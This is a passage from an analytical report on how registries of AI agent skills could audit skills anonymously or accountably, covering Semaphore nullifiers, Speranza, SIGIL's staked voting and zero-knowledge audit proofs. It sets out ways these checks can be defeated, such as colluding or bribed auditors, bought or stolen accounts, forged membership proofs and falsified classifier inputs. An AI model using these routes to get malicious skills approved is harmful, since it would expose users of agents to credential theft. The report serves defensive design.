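The user learns that one of the twelve accredited auditors passed these files by a stated method, but not which one, or whether that person works for the skill's publisher. Two verdicts on different skills have unrelated nullifiers, so nobody can tell from the proofs whether the same auditor gave both.

The same secret and content hash always give the same nullifier, *n*. If an auditor tries to pass the CSV skill twice, the two records carry identical nullifiers and the registry rejects the later one. An auditor who got two commitments onto the list, each with a different secret, could still vote twice, so the registry has to check identities carefully when it accredits people.

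The rule also makes it hard for honest auditors to change or renew a verdict. An auditor who passes a skill in December, finds a flaw in January and votes "fail" will produce the same nullifier both times, as will one who renews an expired verdict. The registry could let a newer record replace an older one with the same nullifier, which would reveal that one person gave both verdicts but not who that person is. Alternatively, it could add the calendar quarter to the scope, so that each auditor gets one vote per skill per quarter.

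Auditors who belong to two registries need a further precaution. A privacy guide proposed for Semaphore's documentation points out that the nullifier does not depend on the group. If both registries use the bare content hash as the scope, an auditor with one secret will leave the same nullifier in both. An observer would then know that the auditor belongs to both groups, and there may be only one such person. Using a separate secret for each registry or adding the registry's name to the scope prevents this.

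A stolen secret has worse consequences, because the thief can hash it with the content hash of every skill in the registry and look for matching nullifiers, exposing every verdict the auditor gave under that secret. An auditor can also sell a vote by showing the buyer the secret, which lets the buyer confirm with the same calculation that the auditor cast it. A dishonest auditor can therefore still seek out a briber, even though anonymity makes it hard for a briber to find the right auditor.

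Semaphore's default rule for old roots would also need changing. A group's root changes when a member joins or leaves, and Semaphore accepts proofs made with the old root for only one more hour. An audit record may have to last three months, so the loader would instead need to confirm that *R* was the current root when the record entered the registry. A transparency log could show this.

These proofs take little time to produce and check. HashCloak's *Benchmarks for Semaphore Noir* compares the current version of Semaphore with a rewrite. On a MacBook Air, the current version took 175 milliseconds to produce a proof for a group of one, 285 for a group of 100 and 387 for a group of 2,000. Checking a proof took under 9 milliseconds at every group size. Checking one on the Ethereum blockchain uses about 285,600 units of gas, which is how Ethereum measures and charges for computation. A simple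 payment uses nearly fourteen times less.

Flaws in the software are a bigger worry than its speed. In May 2025 the security firm OtterSec reported a flaw in a component of Semaphore that allowed people outside a group to produce valid proofs of membership. PSE, the team that maintains Semaphore, released a corrected component on 30 June, according to its notice *Under-Constrained Bug in BinaryMerkleRoot Circuit (Fixed in v2.0.0)*. PSE's own audit of that version of Semaphore had covered the circuits, the programs that define what a proof establishes. In a skill registry, such a flaw would have let anyone issue an accredited "pass". Anonymity would have made the forgery harder to notice, because no auditor could have seen their own name on a verdict they never gave.

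The repair also required a new setup ceremony. Semaphore's proofs depend on public parameters that people generate together from secret random numbers, and someone who knew all of the numbers could forge proofs. More than 400 people took part in the ceremony, which ended in July 2024. The parameters are safe if at least one participant destroyed their secret number.

### Speranza, the nearest tested system

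Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2023) built and measured *Speranza*, a system that hides the identities of the people who sign software packages. A Speranza signature shows that a package came from its authorised maintainer. It doesn't require anyone to have examined the code, so Speranza is not an audit system.

The project grew out of a problem with Sigstore, a free service that lets developers sign packages by logging in to an email or similar account. Developers don't have to look after a long-lived private key, but Sigstore publishes the address they logged in with. Proposals to adopt it for RubyGems and Crates.io, the main package registries for Ruby and Rust, stalled partly because of this.

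Speranza replaces the address with a commitment that hides it. Suppose the maintainer's identity, written as a number, is *x*. The package repository picks a random number *j* and publishes

*a* = *g*^*x* · *h*^*j*,

where *g* and *h* are fixed public values. Without *j*, nobody can work back from *a* to *x*, or even test a guess. When the maintainer logs in to sign a new release, a certificate authority (the service that confirms who controls a key) picks its own random number *k* and issues a certificate containing

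*b* = *g*^*x* · *h*^*k*.

Although the two values look unrelated, dividing one by the other cancels the identity and leaves *a*/*b* = *h*^(*j* − *k*). The maintainer receives *j* from the repository and *k* from the certificate authority, so the maintainer can prove in zero knowledge that *a* and *b* contain the same identity. If the identities differed, a power of *g* would remain, and no one knows how to write that as a power of *h*. Merrill and colleagues call such a pair identity co-commitments.

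The maintainer signs the package with a new key, attaches the certificate and the proof, and can then discard the key. A user looks up *a* for that package, then checks the certificate, the signature and the proof. The user can see that one maintainer signed several releases of the same package, but cannot tell whether that person maintains any other packages.

The public therefore learns no names, but the certificate authority and the repository do. An attacker who broke into the certificate authority could see who maintainers were as they signed. An attacker who broke into the repository could not read the names but could test guesses. Having to guess protects a maintainer who might be anyone with an email account, but if a registry used the same method for a published list of twelve auditors, the attacker would need at most twelve guesses.

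Hiding names also weakens one of Sigstore's defences. Sigstore logs every certificate with a readable address, so developers can watch for certificates they never requested. Speranza's log would contain only commitments, so an attacker who controlled both the certificate authority and a maintainer's account at the repository could publish a malicious release in the maintainer's name without detection. Merrill and colleagues accept this weakness in exchange for privacy and leave a better defence to future work.

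The tests ran on a desktop computer with a simulated repository of 3.2 million packages, more than npm held at the time, which was the largest real repository the paper lists. Signing took 404 microseconds and checking took 372. To look up a package's commitment, a user downloads about 1.6 kilobytes, even with ten million packages, whereas the full list would take about 300 megabytes. Adding co-commitments to Sigstore's certificate authority took 115 lines of new code and changes to five existing lines. These results come from a prototype tested without real maintainers or attackers.

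A registry could adapt Speranza for audits by publishing a fresh set of commitments for each skill, one for every accredited auditor. An auditor would prove a match with one of them. Two votes by the same person on the same skill would match the same commitment, so the registry would not need a separate nullifier. Measured times suggest that producing a proof would be several hundred times faster than with Semaphore and checking one more than twenty times faster, but both systems are so fast compared with an audit that the difference hardly matters. The more important difference is that the registry would hold the information needed to link auditors to verdicts, which it would not hold with Semaphore. OpenReview held that kind of information about ICLR's reviewers, and a single bug exposed it.

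Other designs provide part of what an anonymous audit needs. *Anoiden* uses Semaphore to let people log in to a service without revealing who they are, even if the service and the identity provider share what they know. *Midnight Agent Identity Standard (MAIS)*, a draft for the Midnight blockchain, can hide both an AI agent's identity and the evidence behind its reputation score. Its most trusted class of validators would pass a zero-knowledge identity check, but the draft also gives every validator a running accuracy score, which seems to require linking each validator's verdicts. *VeriSBOM* (2026), a system for proving facts about a hidden list of software components, notes that Speranza conceals the signer but assumes that everyone can see the software, which is not true of a private skill.

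### How many people an auditor can hide among

A membership proof hides an auditor among everyone under the root, but an observer can often rule some of them out. Suppose a skill includes a script in Rust and only three of the twelve auditors can review Rust. The publisher then has a one in three chance of guessing which auditor rejected it, instead of one in twelve. The group of people who could plausibly have done something is called the anonymity set, and here it has three members.

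It can be smaller still in effect. If one of the three does most of the registry's Rust work, the publisher might put the chances at 80%, 10% and 10%. A common way to measure this is to calculate the entropy of the guesses,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

and take 2^*H* as the effective size of the set. Three equally likely suspects give exactly 3. The uneven guesses give about 1.9, slightly less cover than two equally likely suspects would have. Even that figure flatters the main suspect's position, since a publisher who named that person would be right four times in five.

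Requiring several verdicts weakens anonymity further. If the registry requires three votes on every skill, all three Rust reviewers must vote, and the nullifiers show that three different people did. The publisher then knows who reviewed the skill and, if the verdicts agree, how each reviewer voted. If two votes are enough, each of the three has a two-in-three chance of having voted.

The guide proposed for Semaphore suggests groups of 10 to 20 for feedback in small teams, 50 to 100 for votes in organisations and at least 500 for whistleblowing. These are rules of thumb, not based on measurements. An auditor who fails a large company's skill is arguably closer to a whistleblower than to someone filling in a team survey. If a quarter of auditors can review Rust, as in the group of twelve, the group would need 2,000 auditors to hide a Rust reviewer among 500 people who can review Rust. Semaphore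 can produce a proof for a group that large in under half a second. Finding 2,000 competent auditors is much harder, and a registry that lowered its standards to reach that number would make each verdict less reliable.

A small group with public membership is also vulnerable because a publisher who can't tell which of twelve auditors failed a skill can threaten all twelve or try to bribe each in turn. Keeping the membership private would help, but users would then have to take the registry's word that the members are qualified.

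Timing can narrow the set further. An auditor who always publishes at 6 p.m. Tokyo time reveals a likely time zone, and one who never publishes during a particular conference may have been there. Semaphore's proposed guide recommends random delays, but its sample code waits for up to five minutes, which would hide very little about an audit that took a day. A registry could instead release all verdicts once a week, but users might then wait up to seven days for a warning about a malicious skill. It could publish urgent warnings immediately, but those are the verdicts most likely to provoke retaliation.

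Written findings can also identify an auditor. An observer can compare their style with reports the auditor has published under their own name, and an unusual choice of tools in the "method" field may point to one person. If similar wording links several verdicts, an observer can compare the possible reviewers of each. For example, if only A, B and C could have reviewed one skill and only C and D another, and one person wrote both verdicts, that person was C. The registry could replace free text with a fixed list of findings and severities, but users and developers would lose the explanation that helps them understand and fix a flaw.

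Blockchain transactions and payments can also help identify an auditor. An auditor who submits a verdict to a blockchain from their own wallet links it to the wallet's address and to every other verdict sent from that address. A relay, a service that submits transactions for other people, removes that link, although it may record the auditor's internet address. The registry also has to pay its auditors. Sending a fee for each audit to a known account would undo the anonymity. Paying all twelve auditors the same amount each month would preserve it, but auditors who did no work would be paid too.

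The registry usually knows the members' names, because it checked their qualifications. It can be kept from learning who wrote which verdict if auditors produce their proofs on their own computers and submit them through a network that hides their addresses. But it will find out anyway if it assigns skills to particular auditors or logs who downloads each skill. Auditors could choose their own work instead of being assigned it, but obscure skills might then go unexamined. Among Doe and Whittaker's respondents who had faced legal threats, personally or through an employer, 17% had received a subpoena or another demand for information. A court can order a registry to hand over its records, so auditors are safest if it never keeps any that link them to their verdicts.

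A dishonest registry could also fill the anonymity set with fake members. If it listed one real auditor and eleven commitments of its own, every proof would still be valid, but the registry would know that any proof it had not made came from that auditor. The auditor would see twelve entries and feel hidden. To prevent this, each auditor could publish a signed statement claiming one commitment on the list, which would show that the members are real people without revealing how any of them voted. Everyone would also have to see the same list, because a registry that gave each auditor a different one could identify them by the root in their proofs.

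## The case for named auditors with money and reputation at stake

An anonymous auditor who passes a malicious skill can avoid the consequences. People who object to anonymity argue that an audit's value depends on how much its author would lose if it were wrong. They want a registry to publish who gave each verdict, track how accurate each auditor's past verdicts were, and hold a deposit that the auditor forfeits for a bad one. A named auditor is easier to find and bribe, but also has more to lose by accepting.

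### Chains of named vouchers

One early proposal came from eudaemon_0, the agent whose post about unsigned skills started the debate on Moltbook. The agent wanted every skill to carry an "isnad chain" showing who wrote it, who audited it and who vouches for it (Specter, 2026, *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library*). In Islamic scholarship, an isnad is the list of people who passed on a hadith, a saying of the Prophet Muhammad. Scholars judged a saying partly by the honesty and memory of each person on the list.

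*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) traces isnad on Moltbook to AI-Noon, an agent that assists a Muslim household in Singapore and described the idea there before eudaemon_0 made it popular. The agents who took up isnad rarely followed it. More than two-thirds of their posts and comments about it named neither agent, and the rest named eudaemon_0 over AI-Noon by 42 to one. Agents are therefore unlikely to maintain a chain of names unless software requires it.

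The comparison with hadith is also inexact. A narrator could misremember a saying, so scholars had to assess everyone who passed it on. A content hash shows whether a skill has changed along the way, so the auditors' judgment matters more than who passed on the files. *The Supply Chain Attack on AI Agents* (Cai, 2026) sketches a chain for a weather skill that runs back through three earlier versions and ends with a single dated audit. Unless that audit gives the current version's hash, the chain isn't evidence that anyone has examined that version.

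Two rules from hadith scholarship do carry over. A chain of narrators is only as reliable as its weakest member, and separate chains that agree make a claim more credible. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) applies both rules to AI systems that pass factual claims from one model to another. If three auditors each independently miss one malicious skill in ten, all three will miss the same one only once in a thousand. If all three run the same scanner, they will still miss one in ten. eudaemon_0 made the same point about narrators who share their methods: "the chain doesn't add corroboration — it just adds length".

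Raja tested the approach on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. The software held back every claim that had passed through a source with a failing grade, as its rules required. It was less successful at working out the grades from evidence of past errors. It recovered three of four but missed the source with the highest error rate, which had appeared too rarely to be graded. A skill registry would have the same trouble with an auditor who has given only a few verdicts. Raja also excludes collusion, which would have been easy on Moltbook. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Moltbook Case and How We Need to Think about Agent Security*, people could create agents freely, and an agent's identity was little more than a label. One person could therefore have supplied the author, the auditor and all the vouchers.

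### What a verified identity buys

MolTrust's *1,184 Malicious AI Skills* (2026) attributes the attacks on ClawHub to anonymous publishing. MolTrust would give each publisher a permanent identifier, recorded on a blockchain, and a trust score that agents check before installing anything. The company's sample code prints "safe to install" for any publisher with a recorded identity and a score of at least 0.5.

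Four months later, MolTrust's *Hermes Agent's skill trust model is a four-repo allowlist* (2026) made a more careful case. It criticises the Hermes agent for trusting four organisations by name and treating everyone else alike, so that a publisher with a year of good work has the same standing as an account five minutes old. But it also discusses xz-utils, a compression tool found on many Linux systems, where someone using the name Jia Tan contributed legitimate work for about three years, became a co-maintainer and then added a backdoor. MolTrust concedes that a reputation system would have rated this person highly until then, and now describes identity as "damage-limitation infrastructure, not a goodness oracle".

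On this account, an identity that takes time or money to build deters betrayal, because the owner can use it for only one attack. After an attack, people can also use the identity to tell which other work to distrust. Both arguments apply to auditors as well as publishers. If Jia Tan had been an auditor, a registry could at least have rechecked every skill that Jia Tan had passed. MolTrust discloses that it sells identity services, but the argument doesn't depend on its product. It does require that new identities take time or money to build, because a permanent public record cannot stop someone from registering a second name.

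Other projects use financial deposits, called stakes. Under counterspec's *$ISNAD*, a draft protocol, auditors stake tokens to vouch for a skill. They earn a return if the skill stays clean and lose the tokens if someone finds malware in it, a penalty called slashing. In AgentVouch, people stake money on a skill's author and share 40% of the price of each sale. SkillBond has developers stake at least $25 on their own skills.

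But the size of the stake can mislead users. counterspec's documentation labels a skill "trusted" once 10,000 tokens are staked on it and describes that level as a sign of a deep audit. An attacker could buy the label for their own malware and still profit if it stole more than the tokens were worth.

### How SIGIL's committee reaches a verdict

SIGIL, the registry design that binds audits to exact content, uses both money and reputation, but only reputation affects a vote's weight. Shen and colleagues left stakes out of the weighting so that a rich attacker could not buy the result. An auditor joins by depositing a minimum stake and starts with a reputation of 100 out of 1,000.

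When a developer submits a skill, at least five auditors must claim the task. Each examines the skill by any method and votes "safe", "unsafe" or "abstain". The registry then calculates

score = (total reputation of those voting "safe") / (total reputation of those voting "safe" or "unsafe")

and approves the skill if the score is at least 0.6. If too few auditors come forward, the reward rises by 25% of its original value for each waiting period that passes, which should help obscure skills find reviewers.

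Suppose the five auditors have reputations of 900, 500, 100, 100 and 100, a total of 1,700. If only the first votes "unsafe", the score is 800/1,700, or 0.47, and the registry rejects the skill. If only the second votes "unsafe", the score is 1,200/1,700, or 0.71, and the registry approves it. Four of the five vote "safe" in both cases. The first auditor has a veto but can't approve a skill alone, since 900/1,700 is 0.53. If two newcomers also vote "safe", the score rises to 0.65 and the registry approves the skill.

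As soon as the vote closes, auditors who voted with the outcome receive a reward, and those who voted against it lose part of their stake. Reputation changes later, depending on how the skill turns out. An auditor who voted "safe" gains 15 points if the skill gets through a monitoring period without incident, and loses 30 if someone proves it malicious. Reputation also decays slowly, so auditors can't rely on past work to maintain it.

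Anyone with evidence against an approved skill can ask for a re-audit. If the re-audit overturns the verdict, the auditors who approved the skill forfeit more of their stakes. The challenger gets 30% of the forfeited money, the auditors who had voted "unsafe" share 40%, and the registry's treasury keeps the rest. If the re-audit confirms the verdict, the challenger pays for it.

### Whether the rewards favour truth or agreement

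Let *R* be the base reward for auditing a skill. An auditor who votes with the outcome receives *R* multiplied by their reputation as a fraction of 1,000, which can be called *f*. An auditor who votes against it loses 2*R*, whatever their reputation. Someone who matches the outcome with probability *p* breaks even, before fees and the cost of doing the audit, when

*p* × *f* × *R* = (1 − *p*) × 2*R*,

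which gives *p* = 2/(2 + *f*). For a newcomer, *f* is 0.1 and *p* is about 95%. At full reputation, *f* is 1 and *p* is 67%. A newcomer who is right nine times in ten will therefore lose money at first, even if the committee is always right.

The payment also depends on agreeing with the committee rather than on being right. With the five auditors above, a "safe" vote always loses money if the first auditor votes "unsafe", so a newcomer who wants to be paid has a reason to guess how the first auditor will vote. If auditors can see earlier votes, they can copy them. Commitments like those described earlier would prevent copying, but auditors could still guess.

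The re-audit is supposed to reward honest dissent. Suppose one auditor is sure a skill is malicious but expects the other four to approve it. Voting "unsafe" costs 2*R* immediately. If a re-audit later overturns the approval, the other four forfeit a total of 8*R* and the dissenter receives 40% of that, or 3.2*R*. Voting with the others earns *f* × *R* but costs 2*R* if the approval is overturned. Dissent therefore pays better only if the chance of a successful re-audit exceeds (2 + *f*)/5.2, assuming auditors keep their original rewards. That is 40% for a newcomer and 58% for someone with full reputation. Two dissenters do worse, because three approvers forfeit only 6*R*, and each dissenter's share of 1.2*R* doesn't cover the 2*R* they lost. The dissenters also gain reputation, which Shen and colleagues count as part of the compensation.

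Economists have devised payments that depend less on siding with the majority. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes several, including the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people collectively predicted. If auditors expect 10% of their colleagues to vote "unsafe" and 30% do, the "unsafe" voters earn a bonus despite being a minority. But percentages mean little in a committee of five. BornAgainBeardy reports that on Moltbook an agent called bicep suggested a market in which agents who had read a skill's code would bet on whether it was malicious. Such a market would pay most to agents who were right when others were wrong, but someone would still have to establish whether the skill was malicious before the bets could pay out.

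### The equilibrium argument and the simulation

Shen and colleagues reply with a game-theoretic model of one developer, who submits a benign or malicious skill, and one auditor, who votes truthfully or falsely. The model assumes that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully, so the outcome is always correct. A truthful auditor earns the reward, while a false vote costs 2*R*, which is assumed to be more than any bribe. The auditor therefore always does better by voting truthfully, and since a malicious skill never gets through, the developer does best to submit a benign one. These choices are the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

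The result follows from the assumptions, but they exclude much of the problem. When the 19 other auditors vote truthfully, an auditor agrees with the majority by telling the truth. If most of a committee has taken bribes, the bribed auditors collect rewards and the honest ones pay penalties, at least until a re-audit. It is also unclear why a bribe should stay below 2*R*, since the penalty depends on the length of the skill and the bribe depends on what the skill could steal.

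In a second test, Shen and colleagues simulated 20 auditors, 15 honest and five malicious, over 600 rounds, with five auditors chosen at random for each round. Each auditor began with 100 credits and a reputation of 100. The last column below shows the break-even formula applied to each group's final reputation.

| Auditors | Correct votes | Final credits | Final reputation | Correct votes needed to break even |
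|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully honest | 100% | 189.25 | 745 | 73% |
| Honest but fallible | 80% | 147.66 | 327 | 86% |
| Malicious, stealthy | 50% | 34.59 | 12 | 99% |
| Malicious, default | 30% | 0 | 6 | More than 99% |

In the simulation, honest auditors made money and malicious ones went broke, as intended. However, it paid every auditor 0.56 credits per correct vote, the rate for full reputation, while SIGIL's own rule would pay a newcomer 0.056. Under that rule, an auditor who is right 80% of the time would lose about 0.18 credits per vote at the start, and about 0.08 even after reaching a reputation of 327. These auditors profit in the simulation, but the published rule would slowly drive them out, and raising the penalty to deter bribes would do so faster. In a separate test with the penalty doubled to 4*R*, an auditor with 80% accuracy lost 64.71 credits over 600 rounds.

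### When auditors collude

Shen and colleagues also simulated 20 auditors over 100 rounds, with 20%, 30% or 40% of them colluding to give false verdicts. They report that accuracy improved over time at all three levels as the colluders lost reputation, and say that SIGIL can tolerate up to 40% colluders.

The improvement matters because a committee whose members all have the same reputation is much weaker. Suppose eight of 20 auditors collude, the registry draws five at random, and every honest auditor recognises the malicious skill. Three colluders are enough to reach a score of 0.6, and the chance of drawing at least three is about 30%. That chance falls to 13% if six of the 20 collude, and to 3% if four do. The registry is therefore most vulnerable at the beginning, before any auditor has a record.

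SIGIL's written rules also let auditors choose which tasks they claim, so colluders could all claim an accomplice's skill as soon as it appears, rather than wait to be picked at random. A registry could prevent this by choosing the committee at random from everyone who volunteers.

Shen and colleagues assume throughout that honest auditors hold most of the reputation. Stakes and penalties may help preserve that honest majority, but they can't restore it once it is lost, because whoever holds the majority decides whom to penalise. SkillBond therefore starts with an appointed committee, arguing that attackers could game fully decentralised slashing on the first day.

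### Holding an anonymous auditor to account

SIGIL publishes each reviewer's identity and vote, but it requires only a stake from new auditors, not proof of legal identity, so a "named" auditor can be an account whose owner is unknown. SIGIL needs a link between an auditor's verdicts and something the auditor can lose. A legal name adds the threat of lawsuits and makes it harder to start again under a new identity, but it also exposes the auditor to the pressures that anonymity is meant to prevent. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* notes that fear of retaliation biases public feedback, so auditors listed by legal name may cast fewer honest "unsafe" votes.

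Suppose that one of twelve anonymous auditors passed the CSV skill and a re-audit then finds the step that uploads users' files. The registry has four main ways to respond, if it prepared for them in advance:

| Arrangement | What the registry can do | What it costs in anonymity |
|---|---|---|
| An authority that can reveal signers | Identify the auditor and recheck all their work | Everyone depends on the authority, even for old verdicts |
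| An anonymous deposit | Take the money behind this verdict | The auditor hides only among people with deposits |
| Removal from the group | Block the auditor's future verdicts | Almost none |
| A lasting pseudonym | Lower the auditor's score and recheck all verdicts under that name | Anyone can compare all the auditor's verdicts |

Group signatures give a manager the power to reveal who signed. *Aca 2.0* (2014), a proposal for academic publishing, gives that power to an escrow service that knows who is behind each reviewer's pseudonym. If a reviewer's work is consistently poor, an authorised investigation can identify the reviewer, but the people who complained never learn the name. A skill registry would need the same rule, or publishers would file complaints to find out who had failed their skills. The registry could also divide the key that reveals identities among five organisations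 and require three to cooperate. That makes abuse less likely, but an honest auditor still has to trust those organisations for as long as the records exist.

An auditor can put money at stake anonymously by paying a fixed deposit into a common pool, along with a commitment to a secret number. To publish a verdict, the auditor proves in zero knowledge that one of the unused deposits is theirs and reveals a nullifier that marks it as used, without showing which deposit it is. If the verdict stands until it expires, the auditor can withdraw the money to a new account. If a re-audit overturns the verdict, the registry cancels the withdrawal. Every deposit must be the same size, because an unusual amount would identify its owner. An auditor with 50 verdicts in force needs 50 deposits, which favours auditors with money. The penalty deters even an auditor who plans to quit, but an auditor can still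 profit from a bribe larger than the deposit.

**Removal from the group.** Websites that accept anonymous visitors have a similar problem, because they can't tell a troublemaker from anyone else. Henry and Goldberg's *Formalizing Anonymous Blacklisting Systems* examines systems that let a site ban such a visitor without learning who it is. A skill registry could do this with the nullifiers it already has. It would put the nullifier from the bad verdict on a list and require every auditor who votes later to prove that their secret doesn't produce any nullifier on the list, which the banned auditor can't do.

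The proof gets longer as the list grows, which has been a serious problem for large websites. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) and *ShadowBlock* (2025) both aim to reduce the work. A registry with a few dozen auditors would have a short list, so the older methods might be adequate.

More seriously, a ban affects only future verdicts. If the banned auditor also passed 40 other skills, nobody can tell which ones, and users will keep relying on those records. The registry could require auditors to renew every record each week with a new proof that they are not on the ban list. The banned auditor's records would then lapse within seven days. But if many lapsed at once, observers could guess that they came from the same person.

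The nullifier formula can also give an auditor a **lasting pseudonym**. If the auditor hashes their secret with the registry's name instead of the skill's content hash, all their verdicts carry the same tag. Users can then see that the person who passed the CSV skill has been right 200 times before, and the registry can recheck all 200 verdicts if that one proves corrupt. The auditor can't start again under a new tag without a new accreditation. But a publisher can search all 201 reports for a familiar writing style, time zone or speciality, and one correct guess identifies the author of every report.

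*zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a way for auditors to keep a reputation without linking their verdicts. The auditor's score stays on their own computer, and the public sees only a commitment to it. Each verdict comes with a callback, which the registry can use weeks later to send a penalty to whoever gave that verdict. To keep using the score, the auditor must apply the penalty and prove in zero knowledge that they have done so. The registry could take 30 points from the person who passed the CSV skill without learning who they are or what else they have audited.

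SIGIL's weighted votes would need a further change, since an exact reputation score of 885 could identify one person among twelve. Auditors could instead prove that their score lies in a broad band, such as 500 to 1,000, without revealing the exact number. The technique is also far from ready for use. The researchers' release, *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), describes the software as "full of security vulnerabilities" and suitable only for testing performance.

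### Fake, stolen and sold identities

All of these penalties are less effective if someone can easily open another auditor account. SIGIL defends against this by limiting how much influence new accounts have and how much they earn. Shen and colleagues tested this defence on committees of five in which the malicious members all voted to approve a malicious skill. With a starting reputation of 100, the skill was approved in 0.18% of trials when 30% of auditors were malicious and 0.84% when 40% were. With a starting reputation of 400, the figures rose to 2.79% and 7.89%.

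An attacker can also be patient, as Jia Tan was. Ignoring the slow decay, an account needs only 54 correct votes to raise its reputation from 100 to over 900, and most skills are easy to judge correctly because they are benign. Two correct votes at 15 points each cancel the 30-point penalty for a bad one, although Shen and colleagues say the larger penalty stops attackers from making up for bad votes with many easy ones. An auditor with full reputation who betrays users once in ten votes would still gain an average of 10.5 points and about 0.39 credits per vote. The simulation didn't include such an attacker, and even its stealthiest attackers voted falsely half the time. It would be hard to punish this auditor more severely without also punishing honest auditors who are wrong as often.

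Checking passports would make fake accounts harder to create, whether or not the auditors' verdicts are anonymous, but it cannot show who is using a member's key. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a widely used package for connecting software to language models, after a compromised security scanner exposed the project's publishing credentials. Cai notes that Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected companies. The releases came through the project's real account, so checking the publisher's identity would not have caught them.

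A named auditor whose key is stolen may notice a verdict they never gave. An anonymous auditor can also notice one by searching the registry for nullifiers that their secret would produce. The anonymous auditor then needs a way to cancel the stolen secret without revealing which past verdicts were theirs. Ian Miers, who worked on *zk-promises*, discussed stolen accounts as one of the difficulties of such systems on the podcast Zero Knowledge.

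Selling an account is harder to detect because the owner cooperates. A SIGIL account with a reputation of 900 could be worth more to an attacker than to an auditor who is about to retire, and the buyer would get its influence along with the key. A well-known security company can't transfer its name as easily. For anonymous auditors, the registry could make the secret that signs verdicts also control a large deposit, so anyone who shared the secret would risk the recipient taking the money. This discourages lending a key to a stranger, but a buyer can remove the risk by paying for the deposit as well as the key.

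## The case for proving that an audit was carried out

A bought or stolen account is dangerous because users rely on whoever holds the auditor's key. If a program carries out the audit, users could instead rely on an execution proof, which is evidence that a specified program ran on files with a given content hash and returned a given result. The person running the program cannot change a "fail" to a "pass", so a publisher gains nothing by threatening or bribing them.

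A publisher could still put pressure on the people who write the audit program or on those who choose which programs a registry accepts. But the same program audits every skill, and if its code is public, a favour to one publisher is hard to hide.

### When rerunning the audit is enough

If the skill and the scanner are public, and the scanner always gives the same result for the same files, users can run the scanner themselves, which can be much quicker than checking a proof. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, ran a small C compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which executes an ordinary program and produces a proof of what it did. A compiler applies fixed rules to code, much as a simple scanner does. For 200 randomly generated programs, the median time was 0.0092 seconds to compile normally, 79 seconds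 to compile with a proof and 50 seconds to check the proof, so rerunning the compiler was over 5,000 times faster than checking the proof.

An execution proof is more useful when users can't rerun the audit. A company may want to sell a skill without showing its files first, or an owner may keep the scanner's rules secret so that attackers can't test their skills against them. Rerunning can also cost too much, especially if a language model spends an hour on each audit, and the model may give a different answer the second time.

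If the scanner is secret, a proof can show that the same program examined every skill, but a program that always returns "pass" would produce equally valid proofs. Someone users trust would therefore have to inspect the scanner and publish its hash.

### How a zero-knowledge audit works

Suppose the CSV skill is private. Let *S* be its files, *r* its content hash, *P* a public scanner and *v* the verdict. The publisher proves this statement:

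"I know files *S* such that H(*S*) = *r* and *P*(*S*) = *v*."

Everyone can see *r*, *P* and *v*, but only the publisher sees *S*. A buyer later hashes the files they receive and checks that the result is *r*.

To produce the proof, software first turns both calculations into a circuit, a long list of equations that use only addition and multiplication. Suppose the scanner passes a skill only if it makes no network calls. Let *c* be the number of calls, and let *v* be 1 for "pass" and 0 for "fail". Two equations fix the verdict:

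*v* = 1 − *c* · *u*

*c* · *v* = 0

Here *u* is an extra private number that the publisher supplies. If *c* is 0, the first equation makes *v* equal to 1. If *c* is anything else, the second equation makes *v* equal to 0, and the publisher satisfies the first by setting *u* to 1/*c*. The publisher can't choose the verdict in either case.

Other equations count the calls in the bytes of *S*, and still others compute the hash from the same bytes. They must share this input because otherwise the publisher could scan the files of a harmless skill, hash those of a malicious one, and get a "pass" for the malicious skill.

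A zkVM records every instruction and memory access and generates the equations from that record, so nobody has to write them by hand. In Ron and Monperrus's system, the proof comes with a hash of the input and the program's output, and the person checking it also supplies the program's expected hash. Ron and Monperrus tried substituting the compiler, altering the source code or the output, and reusing an old proof, and the check correctly failed every time.

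Proving time grew roughly in proportion to file size, reaching 979 seconds for the slowest program. If a scanner did about as much work per kilobyte as this compiler, proving an audit of a typical 13-kilobyte skill would take two or three minutes on a similar desktop computer. That wait is acceptable for an audit that many people will rely on.

The label "zero-knowledge" needs checking too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who work on cryptocurrencies often apply it to any compact proof of a computation, whether or not the proof hides anything. Ron and Monperrus didn't need to hide anything, because their source code, compiler and output were all public, but the publisher of a private skill needs a proof that conceals its input.

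### What SkillGuard's proof leaves out

SkillGuard is a service that attaches zero-knowledge proofs to verdicts on OpenClaw skills. According to SkillGuard's *SSL for Agent Skills*, the service reduces each skill to 35 numbers, including counts of shell commands and network calls, the author's reputation and the number of downloads. A neural network with 4,460 parameters turns these into four scores, from "safe" to "malicious", and further rules turn the scores into a verdict of "allow", "flag" or "deny". Each verdict costs $0.001 and comes with a proof of about 53 kilobytes that anyone can check in milliseconds.

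Let *F* be the step that extracts the 35 numbers, *x* the numbers themselves and *N* the network, with *v* now standing for its result. A complete proof would establish three things about the files *S*:

H(*S*) = *r*, *F*(*S*) = *x* and *N*(*x*) = *v*.

SkillGuard describes its proof as showing that the network "ran correctly on the claimed inputs", but this doesn't establish that the inputs are accurate. Suppose a skill makes 12 network calls and reads three passwords, but a dishonest operator enters zero for both. The network may then classify the skill as safe, and the proof will still be valid. SkillGuard's description also doesn't mention a content hash, without which the same proof could accompany any skill.

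The proof could still be useful for a public skill. If SkillGuard published its extraction code, users could compute most of the 35 numbers themselves and rely on the proof only for the network, whose parameters SkillGuard keeps private. SkillGuard would also have to commit publicly to those parameters, so that it couldn't use a more lenient network for a favoured publisher. Author reputation and download counts aren't in the skill's files and can change, so the same files could get "flag" one week and "allow" the next. An audit record would therefore have to include the values used and the date.

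For a private skill, users can't compute any of the numbers that come from its files, so the proof would have to cover the hashing and extraction as well as the network. Based on the compiler timings, this seems feasible, but it would probably cost much more than a tenth of a cent.

### The cost of proving an audit by a language model

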